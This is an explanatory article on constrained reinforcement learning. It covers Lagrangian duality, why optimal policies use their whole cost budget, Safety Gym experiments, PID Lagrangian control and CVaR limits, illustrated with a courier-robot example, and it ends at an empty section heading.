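# Why constrained agents spend their whole cost budget, and how safety margins guard against underestimated costs

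## What does it mean to give an agent a cost budget?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm or expense under a fixed limit. Engineers use it when a single score describes a task poorly. A factory arm should assemble parts quickly without striking the people beside it, and a wireless sensor should report often without draining its battery. The limit works as a budget, and the best policy tends to spend all of it because a higher cost usually brings more reward. That leaves no room for error if the cost has been underestimated. Designers therefore add safety margins by making the algorithm enforce a stricter limit than the one that really matters.

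At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards add up over an episode (one run from start to finish) or over an endless future, in which case a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, shrinks a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. The expected total is J(π). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, attach a second number to every step, the cost, and total it in the same way to get an expected cost J_C(π). The problem is then:

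maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Many theoretical papers replace the cost with a second reward that must stay above a floor, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

A courier robot makes one delivery per episode, with no discounting. Its fast route crosses a crowded square and brings a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 40. Its slow route goes around the square and brings a reward of 4 at an expected cost of 10. The limit d is 25. The fast route's expected cost is 15 over the limit, an excess called its violation, and the slow route's is 15 under, a gap called its slack. The robot can also choose between the routes at random.

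### The limit applies to an average

If three quarters of a policy's deliveries cost nothing and the rest cost 100, its expected cost is 25. The policy exactly meets the courier's limit, even though a quarter of its deliveries cost four times that limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and counts a limit on expected cumulative cost among the most popular. It attributes this popularity largely to convenience, since cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward. Other constraints in the survey limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or the cost of each step. Another requires the total cost to stay under the limit with probability 1, which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes is stricter than limiting the expected cost.

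With a suitable choice of cost, a limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of ever being unsafe. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode has T+1 steps and the designer will accept a probability δ of ever being unsafe. Each step in an unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1), each step in a safe state costs −δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. This total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ, because it cannot exceed the expected number. Discounting introduces an error that vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the cost limit, because an agent that rarely enters unsafe states can stay in them for many steps when it does.

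### Mixing policies

If the courier takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 10 + 30p. On a chart of reward against cost, these mixtures fill the straight line between the two routes. Any two policies in any CMDP can be mixed in the same way. The agent tosses a weighted coin at the start and follows the chosen policy for the whole episode, so its expected reward and cost are weighted averages of the two policies' values. The set of achievable pairs of expected reward and cost is therefore convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

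Tossing a fresh coin at every step can give different results from tossing one coin at the start. Suppose that two left turns or two right turns reach the goal, but one of each does not. An agent that uses a single toss to decide both turns always reaches the goal, while one that tosses again at the second turn fails half the time. The expected totals are therefore not linear in the action probabilities, and the problem is not convex when written in terms of those probabilities.

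Counting visits removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure q(s,a) is the expected number of times that a policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. Total reward is the sum of q(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, total cost is the sum of q(s,a) c(s,a), and both are linear in q. The CMDP becomes a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

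maximise Σ q(s,a) r(s,a), subject to Σ q(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d, q(s,a) ≥ 0, and for every state s

Σ_a q(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) q(s′,a′)

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving there from s′ after action a′. The last line requires visits to each state to equal starts in it plus discounted arrivals. According to *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), q belongs to some policy exactly when it satisfies these flow equations. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) recovers that policy by dividing q(s,a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of action a there. A policy that randomises its action in each state, with suitable probabilities, can therefore match the averages of any single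 toss at the start.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) notes that an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic best policy, but the best policy for a constrained one may have to be random. With one constraint, very little randomness is needed. *Constrained Markov Decision Process and Optimal Policies*, a course report by Huang and Zhang (2012), goes through a proof by Beutler and Ross that, for long-run average cost, the optimum is either one deterministic policy or a mixture of two. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a linear programme that computes such mixtures.

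### A price on cost

The linear programme needs one unknown for every state-action pair and a known P, which rules it out for a robot with cameras and continuous joints. Most algorithms for such problems put a price on cost instead. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price of zero or more per unit of cost. A policy over the limit pays λ for each unit of excess, and a policy under it earns λ for each unit unspent. For a fixed λ the limit adds only a constant, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step. At a price of 0.1 the courier's fast route is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the slow one 4 − 1 = 3. At 0.3 they are worth −2 and 1, and the slow route wins.

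A designer could set the price by hand, as a penalty. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that tuning this price can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links it to the cost of the resulting policy. For example, the courier takes the fast route, at a cost of 40, when the price is 0.05 or 0.15, and the slow route, at a cost of 10, when the price is 0.25.

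It is better to set the limit and derive λ from it. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L is at least the best reward achievable within the limit, because L adds a nonnegative term to the reward of any policy that stays within the limit. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound. Paternain and colleagues proved that this lowest bound equals the constrained optimum if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with slack, although non-convex problems don't generally guarantee this. Their proof uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures. With neural-network policies, there can be a gap between the two values, but it is at most proportional to the network's approximation error multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

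Dual ascent finds the price by repeated correction. Train a policy at the current price, measure its cost, and update:

new λ = max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The price rises when cost exceeds d and falls otherwise, down to zero if the limit never binds (an instance of complementary slackness). The correction pushes the right way because, as Huang and Zhang show, the cost of the best policy never increases as the price goes up. Paternain and colleagues call the method dual descent, since the update moves downhill on the upper bound.

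With η = 0.01 and a starting price of 0.1, the courier takes the fast route and exceeds the budget by 15, so the price rises to 0.25. Now the slow route is better, the cost is 15 under the budget, and the price drops back to 0.1. The courier keeps switching between these two policies, and neither uses exactly the budget. Vaswani and colleagues handle this by returning the mixture of all the policies found along the way. They prove that, with enough rounds, this mixture comes arbitrarily close to the optimum and to satisfying the constraint.

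In practice, few people train the agent to convergence between updates to the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier). Paternain and colleagues compared exact maximisation at each weight with a single learning step per weight. They used a small grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability although it lay on the shortest path. Exact maximisation effectively closed the gap between the dual bound and the optimum. A single step closed it more slowly and only approximately, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

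### The Slater gap

A policy's slack is how far its cost falls below the limit d. The Slater gap, ζ = d − min J_C(π), is the slack of the safest available policy, the one with the lowest cost. For the courier, it is 25 − 10 = 15. When there are several constraints, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) takes the policy whose smallest slack is largest and uses that smallest slack as the gap.

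The Slater gap ζ determines how often an agent must use its safest policy to gain a given amount of slack. If a policy is exactly at the limit, mixing in the safest policy with probability κ/ζ is enough to create κ units of slack. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) makes this argument in terms of occupancy measures. To gain 3 units, the courier would switch to the slow route on one delivery in five, but if the Slater gap were 3, it would have to do so on every delivery.

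A large gap ζ also keeps the optimal λ small. At the optimal λ, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds the best constrained reward, and the safest policy's Lagrangian is its own reward plus λζ. So λ is at most the difference between those two rewards, divided by ζ. The courier can earn at most 10 and its safest policy earns 4, so its λ is at most (10 − 4)/15 = 0.4. As ζ shrinks towards zero, this bound grows without limit, and dual ascent may have to raise λ very high.

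Data requirements grow as well. Vaswani and colleagues studied how many samples from a simulator are needed to learn a near-optimal policy under a constraint. If the policy may slightly violate the constraint, learning it takes about as many samples as it would with no constraint. Forbidding any violation multiplies that number by a factor that includes 1/ζ², so halving the gap quadruples the data. Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this in general. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same dependence on ζ for agents that learn by acting, without a simulator.

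### True cost and estimated cost

Every formula so far uses the true cost, J_C(π), which nobody observes, so a training algorithm uses an estimate instead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference explicit by writing cost as a function of both the policy and the dynamics of the world. The limit applies under the true dynamics, but the agent has only a model learned from data.

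Part of the error in a cost estimate comes from finite samples. If the cost of the courier's fast route varies from delivery to delivery with a standard deviation of 20, the average over 100 deliveries has a standard error of 2. Four times as many deliveries would halve the standard error.

Approximation adds a different kind of error. Deep reinforcement learning often relies on a cost critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of a state or action under the current policy. The critic can be wrong where data are sparse. Estimating a new policy's cost before running it is harder still. Achiam and colleagues estimate it from the states that the old policy visited, which works well while the two policies stay close. Their worst-case bound on the resulting violation contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. In a learned model of the environment,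 small mistakes about where each action leads can also compound over a long episode. Sometimes the agent must even learn what counts as unsafe from data. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes constraints with no accurate closed-form expression, for which the agent must learn a function that checks each state and action.

The cost function may also leave out some of the harm. The courier's designers might assign a cost to passing too close to pedestrians but forget about blocking wheelchair ramps. Discounting can similarly understate later harm, since with γ at 0.99 a collision at step 200 counts for about 13% as much as one at the start. Data from more deliveries would make the cost estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the wrong quantity. Vaswani and colleagues treat the cost function as known, on the grounds that learning it is easier than learning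 the transitions. That is reasonable for a cost the robot can log, but it doesn't help with harm the designers left out of the cost function.

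## Why does an optimal policy spend its whole budget?

The best policy usually has no slack below its cost limit, so an error in the cost estimate does more damage than it would if the policy stayed well below that limit. A short argument about mixing policies explains why the best policy usually uses its whole budget.

Suppose that a policy π₁ has slack, and that another policy π₂ is over the limit but earns more. The agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode, following π₂ with probability p and π₁ otherwise. Its expected reward rises by p (J(π₂) − J(π₁)). Its expected cost rises too, but the slack covers the increase until p reaches

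p = (d − J_C(π₁)) / (J_C(π₂) − J_C(π₁))

At this value, the mixture costs exactly d and earns more than π₁, so π₁ is not the best policy within the limit. If the better policy is itself within the limit, it beats π₁ without mixing. An optimal policy can therefore leave part of the budget unspent only if no policy earns more, even without the limit.

The argument assumes that a best policy exists. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves this for finite problems by showing that the occupancy measures form a closed and bounded set, on which a continuous reward must reach its maximum. The proof doesn't use a multiplier or a Slater gap.

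The limit also has to apply to an average. A limit on the probability of an event qualifies, because a probability is the average of a number that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. In the two-bridge grid of Paternain and colleagues, the ideal policy would take the unsafe shortcut in the 1% of episodes that the limit allows. If the limit instead applied to every episode, so that each of the courier's deliveries had to cost at most 25, even an occasional trip through the square could break it, and the slow route's slack would go unused.

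### The same result from duality

The Lagrange multiplier gives a second proof, along with a way to check whether a policy is optimal. Let π* be the best policy within the limit, and let λ* be the price that gives the lowest upper bound on its reward. Strong duality means that this bound equals J(π*). It follows that

J(π*) = max_π L(π, λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = J(π*) + λ* (d − J_C(π*)) ≥ J(π*)

The last step holds because neither the price nor the slack is negative. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities must be equalities. The first equality means that π* maximises the Lagrangian at the price λ*. The second means that

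λ* (d − J_C(π*)) = 0

This is complementary slackness. The Lagrange multiplier can be positive only when there is no slack, so if there is slack, the multiplier is zero, the Lagrangian reduces to the reward, and π* is the best policy even without a limit. With several constraints, the same argument shows that the products of each multiplier and its slack sum to zero. No product is negative, so each must be zero. The lecture notes *Linear Optimization* prove the result for linear programmes in this way.

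The full optimality conditions are that π* stays within the limit, λ* is at least zero, π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, and the product of price and slack is zero. Any pair that meets them is optimal. For every policy π within the limit,

J(π) ≤ L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) = J(π*)

Beutler and Ross (1985) proved in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* that a policy solves the constrained problem if it maximises the Lagrangian for some multiplier and its cost exactly equals the budget d.

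All of this depends on strong duality. A finite CMDP can be written as a linear programme over occupancy measures, as in Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), and any linear programme with a finite optimum has a dual with the same optimal value.

Paternain and colleagues cover continuous states and actions by looking at how the best reward, V(d), changes with the limit d. V(d) never falls as d rises, since a looser limit only adds policies. It is also concave, because an agent whose limit is halfway between two others can mix their best policies and earn at least the average of their rewards. The dual bound for λ is the height at d of a straight line of slope λ that rests on top of the curve. On a concave curve, some line touches exactly at d, so the lowest bound equals V(d). If the curve had a dent at d, every line would pass above it there, and the lowest bound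 would exceed V(d). When some policy has slack, d is not at the left-hand end of the curve, where the touching line might have to be vertical.

Strong duality can fail when a policy is judged by its worst case over several possible transition models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval, and finds a gap between the best constrained reward and the lowest dual bound. The gap disappears when the interval shrinks to a single value. Under one transition model, a policy that randomises its action in each state can match the results of tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies, but the same action probabilities may not match them under another model.

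### The courier's optimum

If the courier takes the fast route with probability p, the expected cost is 10 + 30p, which stays within the limit of 25 as long as p is at most 1/2. The best policy therefore takes the fast route half the time. Its expected reward is 7 and its expected cost is exactly 25.

The Lagrangian gives the same answer. With the limit included, the fast route is worth 10 − 15λ and the slow route 4 + 15λ. The dual bound is the larger of the two:

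| Price λ | Fast route | Slow route | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

The bound is lowest at λ = 0.2, where the two lines cross and the bound equals the best constrained reward. This λ is also the slope of V, since each extra unit of budget raises the reward the courier can earn by 0.2, and each unit of margin lowers that reward by the same amount.

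When the Lagrange multiplier is 0.2, both routes give the same value of the Lagrangian, so every mixture of them maximises it. This includes the slow route alone, which leaves a slack of 15, and the fast route alone, which exceeds the budget by 15. The correct multiplier therefore isn't enough to determine the optimal policy. Only the half-and-half mixture also satisfies the condition that the multiplier times the slack equals zero. At any other value of the multiplier, one route is strictly better, which is why dual ascent kept switching between them.

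### How much randomness the optimum needs

Beutler and Ross proved that one constraint needs at most two deterministic policies. Their proof tracks the cost of the best policy as the price rises, and assumes finitely many states, one of which the agent can always reach. If the cost equals d at some price, the best policy at that price is optimal and needs no randomness. Otherwise, the cost jumps past d at a critical price.

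Approaching the critical value of the Lagrange multiplier from below gives a deterministic policy whose cost is over the limit d, and approaching it from above gives one whose cost is under d. Both policies maximise the Lagrangian at the critical value. Beutler and Ross choose between them with a weighted coin toss at every step and show that any such mixture also maximises the Lagrangian there. The mixture's cost changes continuously with the weight of the coin, so some weight makes the cost exactly d.

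Huang and Zhang describe a practical way to find the weight q. They find the best Lagrange multiplier, move it slightly up and down to get the two policies, and choose q so that q times one policy's cost plus (1 − q) times the other's equals the limit. This equation is exact when the agent picks a policy at random once, at the start, but Beutler and Ross warn that it is not exact in general when the agent picks again at every step.

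In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross strengthened their result. The stronger result is that some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic in all others.

For discounted problems, counting the positive variables in the linear programme leads to the same conclusion. With |S| states, the programme has |S| flow equations and one cost limit. If it has an optimum, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where at most |S| + 1 variables are positive, one per constraint. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one positive variable, for the action taken there. That leaves at most one more, which allows a second action in one state. If the optimum has slack, the slack is that remaining variable, so the policy is deterministic. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a similar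 count for a problem with a risk measure.

According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions, counted across all states, than a policy without randomisation. Even a policy that randomises in only one state may do so endlessly, because the agent can keep returning to that state. The paper also describes optimal policies that change over time and limit the number of randomised choices along any one path.

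When constraints overlap, an optimal policy needs less randomness than their number suggests. Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, study K wireless sensors that share a channel. Each sensor has its own transmission budget and a further budget covers all of them, making K + 1 constraints. Only one sensor can transmit at a time, so total use is the sum of the sensors' individual use. Sun and Pappas prove that a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal, one fewer than the usual bound of K + 2. Strictly, each component of the mixture is a policy together with a set of states that it never leaves. In one of their numerical examples, the optimal policy has to randomise.

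### When the optimum leaves budget unspent

The simplest exception is a limit too loose to matter. With a limit of 50, the courier always takes the fast route and leaves 10 units unspent. A designer can detect this by training without the limit and measuring the cost. The unspent amount may not be unique. If a third route also earned 10 but cost 45, the courier could take that route, the fast route, or a mix of the two, leaving anywhere from 5 to 10 units unspent. For this reason, Beutler and Ross assume in their main theorem that the cost of every unconstrained optimum exceeds the limit.

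A multiplier of zero at the end of training doesn't prove that the policy has room for error. With a limit of exactly 40, the fast route uses the whole budget, yet any multiplier from 0 to 0.2 satisfies the optimality conditions.

When there are several constraints, some can have slack at the optimum. They can't all have slack unless the unconstrained optimum is feasible, because otherwise the agent could improve by mixing in a little of a better policy without exceeding any limit. Suppose the fast route drains 5 units of the courier's battery and the slow route drains 2. With a battery limit of 4, the original limit still binds, because the half-and-half mixture uses only 3.5 units of battery. If the battery limit drops to 3, the courier can take the fast route only a third of the time. The cost is then 20, which is 5 below the original limit. This gives the courier a safety margin, but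 a bigger battery would remove it.

At a battery limit of 3.5, both constraints bind and the two multipliers are no longer unique. Any nonnegative pair with 30λ₁ + 3λ₂ = 6 works, including pairs in which one multiplier is zero. Sun and Pappas find this ambiguity inherent in their problem, because only the sum of the shared multiplier and a sensor's own multiplier affects the policy.

At the opposite extreme, the limit may equal the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Every permitted policy then spends the whole budget, but a finite price may not exist. Take an agent that makes a single choice, a number a between 0 and 1, with reward √a, cost a and a limit of 0. The only permitted choice is a = 0. At any price λ of at least 1/2, the Lagrangian is largest at a = 1/(4λ²), so the cost approaches the limit as the price rises but never reaches it. Beutler and Ross identify this as the case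 their method can't handle. This case doesn't arise with finitely many states and actions, because the linear programme then always gives a finite price.

Deterministic policies are a more common exception. If the courier had to take the same route every time, it would take the slow one, earn 4 and leave 15 of its 25 units unspent. The dual bound would still be 7, which is 3 more than the courier earns. McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with even one constraint. With two constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. McMahan's approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best permitted policy, but may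 exceed each limit by a small amount ε.

In a large problem, a deterministic policy can often leave little of the budget unspent. Some optimal policy randomises in only one state, and always taking the lower-cost of the two actions there gives a deterministic policy within the limit. The unspent amount is at most the difference this one decision makes to the total cost. An agent that remembers its past can also alternate between actions instead of randomising. For example, a courier that takes the fast route on every second delivery averages 25 per delivery.

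Continuous states can remove the exception. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that a deterministic optimal policy exists if neither the starting distribution nor any transition puts positive probability on any single state. The policy can then use the state in place of a coin flip. If the courier's starting position varied continuously from delivery to delivery without affecting the routes' rewards or costs, the courier could take the fast route from half of the positions and the slow route from the rest.

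Neural networks restrict the choice of policy in less obvious ways. Paternain and colleagues point out that a network often outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent an even choice between turning hard left and turning hard right, because a bell curve centred between them puts most of its probability on driving straight ahead. If every policy between two good ones is worse than both, the best policy the network can represent may leave some of the budget unspent. In the two-bridge grid, Paternain and colleagues grouped cells and made the agent act identically throughout each group. The duality gap grew as the groups became larger, and with very large groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

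Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. The courier's dual ascent keeps switching routes, so stopping it at any round leaves either a slack or a violation of 15. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) link such oscillation in popular Lagrangian methods to constraint violations and sensitivity to training settings. The remedy is again to mix all the policies found during training, as Hong and Tewari (2024) also do in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*. A designer who deploys only the last network gets whatever cost it had when training stopped, and only measured learning curves can show how close that usually is to the limit.

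## Do trained agents sit at the limit in practice?

In the 2017 experiments that introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the agents ended training very close to their cost limits. Achiam and colleagues trained them on two tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" learned both tasks, and a humanoid learned only Circle. The experiments used five random seeds for each point-mass task and ten for each of the others. The limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather. An agent trained without any constraint exceeded the limit in these tasks, so the limits did restrict the constrained agents.

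CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five cases, and followed the limit almost exactly in the two point-mass tasks. Its update rule helps explain this. At each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change that gains the most reward while keeping the estimated cost within d. If extra cost still brings extra reward, that change uses up the remaining budget. When no small change can bring the policy back within the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to lower the cost.

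In every task except Point-Gather, CPO constrained the true cost plus a term based on the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and the curves plot this sum. The added term is never negative, so when the plotted cost is at the limit, the true cost is at or below it. Only the Point-Gather curve shows the true cost tracking the limit. In a separate comparison that plotted the true cost, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint even without the added term.

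Achiam and colleagues also tested dual ascent with the same kind of policy update. It usually ended within the limit, but often overshot or undershot on the way. In Ant-Circle, the cost stayed close to the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point-mass agents within the limit but greatly reduced their reward. Results with fixed penalties depended heavily on the size of the penalty. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to enormous costs, while with a penalty of 5 the agents never learned to earn any reward.

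### Safety Gym

Many later experiments use Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced it with baseline results and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. A robot moves around an open floor to reach a goal or press a button, and a new goal appears each time it succeeds. It incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, and hazards often lie between it and the goal. The hazards' positions change from episode to episode, and the robot senses them only coarsely.

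An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1, the robot can spend an average of 2.5% of its time in contact with hazards. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) used a limit of 25 for the easy task PointGoal1, but limits between 50 and 200 for Doggo tasks. Exceeding the limit by 10 is therefore a 40% overshoot when the limit is 25, but a 5% overshoot when it is 200.

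### Why the cost oscillates

Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks with the ordinary Lagrangian method. Dual ascent makes the multiplier a running total of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control.

When the cost is over the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the cost comes back down to the limit. The multiplier is therefore at its highest when the agent no longer needs a higher penalty, and the cost keeps falling. The multiplier starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. By the time it is low enough for the cost to climb again, the agent has a lot of unspent budget. The cost and the multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, which Stooke and colleagues recognise as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

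A simplified model makes the cycle explicit. Let e be the excess J_C(π) − d, and suppose that training lowers it at a rate a(λ − λ*), where a is a positive constant and λ* is the multiplier that would hold the cost steady. If λ grows at rate K_I e, then

e″ = −a K_I e

This is the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. Stooke and colleagues, building on Platt and Barr's 1988 work, give a fuller analysis that includes damping, which depends on the curvature of the reward and cost. With enough damping the oscillations die out, but the agent can exceed the limit many times first.

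Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D ∂)

I is the running total of excess cost, kept at zero or above, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three terms give proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering method. The proportional term disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit, so the penalty eases earlier. In the simplified model it adds −a K_P e′ to the right-hand side, which acts as friction. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is climbing, even before it reaches the limit.

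In DoggoButton1, with limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, the cost oscillated when K_I was 0.01 and K_P was 0. Setting K_P to 1 damped the oscillations. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. In DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, a K_P of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001.

A large K_I can also suppress the oscillations, but it lowers reward. In DoggoButton1, a K_I of 0.1 kept the cost under control by swinging the multiplier between extremes, which interfered with learning the task. A K_I of 0.001 with proportional control held the multiplier fairly steady and earned more reward. Stooke and colleagues also added up the violations over all of training in four tasks, averaging four runs per setting. Proportional control lowered this total in all four when K_I was below 0.1.

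With PID control, the agent has fewer violations during training but still ends at the limit if the limit binds. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term because it removes any lasting violation, and the running total in that term settles only when the average cost equals d.

### Recent methods can stop short of the limit

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports results both at the limit and well below it. Its method, COX-Q, is off-policy, meaning it learns from data collected by other policies, including older versions of itself. The policy that explores during training can therefore have a different cost from the one tested.

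In Li and colleagues' Safe Velocity tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold, and the limit is 5 per 1,000 steps. Over ten seeds, COX-Q's exploration cost levelled off near the limit late in training, while its test cost fell to nearly zero. They attribute the low test cost partly to the cost critic, which predicts a range of possible costs and discards the lowest ones. This raises the cost estimate, so the agent keeps its true cost below the limit. The humanoid's cost was also near zero under the competing methods, but only because none of them taught it to walk fast enough to exceed the threshold.

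COX-Q also finished below the limit of 10 in five navigation tasks, although early in training its critic underestimated cost and the agent violated the constraint. For these tasks, Li and colleagues kept all the predicted costs and used a deliberately high estimate of the total.

A limit can also be too strict for the agent to meet. In three simulated driving scenarios, Li and colleagues assigned a cost of 10 to each collision, road departure or serious traffic violation, and set the limit at 0.01. Ignoring discounting, this allows about two such events in 2,000 episodes. COX-Q had between 14 and 103, depending on the scenario, and was still among the safest methods they tested. They set the limit this low so that the agent would stay above it during training and always try to reduce its cost. They trained each method only once on these scenarios, so small differences between methods are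 hard to interpret.

### An average at the limit still allows many violations

An agent can meet its limit on average and still exceed it in most episodes. The table compares four agents whose average cost is exactly 25. Excess cost is the average amount over the limit, counting episodes within the limit as zero.

| Spread of episode costs | Episodes over 25 | Average overrun when over | Excess cost | Average of costliest tenth |
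|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 5 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Exponential (many cheap episodes, a long expensive tail) | 37% | 25 | 9 | 83 |
| 0 in three quarters of episodes, 100 in the rest | 25% | 75 | 19 | 100 |
| 30 in five sixths of episodes, 0 in the rest | 83% | 5 | 4 | 30 |

When the average cost equals the limit, the total overrun equals the total shortfall, so any variation between episodes puts some of them over the limit. If the spread is symmetric, about half of the episodes exceed it. A long tail of high-cost episodes lowers that share but makes the overruns larger, while a few episodes with very low costs can let most of the others go slightly over. The average also restricts how often large overruns can occur. If costs are never negative and average 25, at most half of the episodes can have a cost of 50 or more, and at most a quarter can have a cost of 100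 or more.

Point-Gather is an extreme case, because each bomb adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 0.1. An agent at the limit picks up about one bomb every ten episodes, and any episode with a bomb has a cost of roughly ten times the limit or more. The learning curve that closely follows the limit therefore averages many episodes with no cost and a few far over the limit.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. They propose also measuring the expected length of an agent's longest run of unsafe steps. Under this measure, ten unsafe steps in a row are worse than ten isolated ones, even though both add the same amount to the total cost.

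### Limiting the tail

Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and the designer chooses what fraction of episodes to include. The last column of the table shows each agent's CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes. All four agents would fail a CVaR limit of 25, although they meet the same limit on average cost.

Yang and colleagues introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic in 2021. According to Li and colleagues, it updates both the policy and the multiplier using a CVaR-based upper estimate of cost instead of the average. The agent is more cautious when CVaR covers a smaller fraction of the worst outcomes.

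This creates slack in the average cost, by an amount that depends on the spread. To bring the CVaR of the bell curve down to 25 without changing its standard deviation, the agent would have to lower its average cost to about 16. With an exponential spread, the average would have to be about 7.6. In both cases, around 4% of episodes would still exceed 25, because CVaR limits the average of the worst tenth and some of those episodes cost more than that average.

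The tail is harder to measure than the mean, since 100 test episodes contain only ten from the highest-cost tenth. A CVaR limit also depends on the accuracy of the predicted costs. If the critic underestimates every cost by 5, it underestimates the CVaR by 5.

### Fewer violations can mean larger ones

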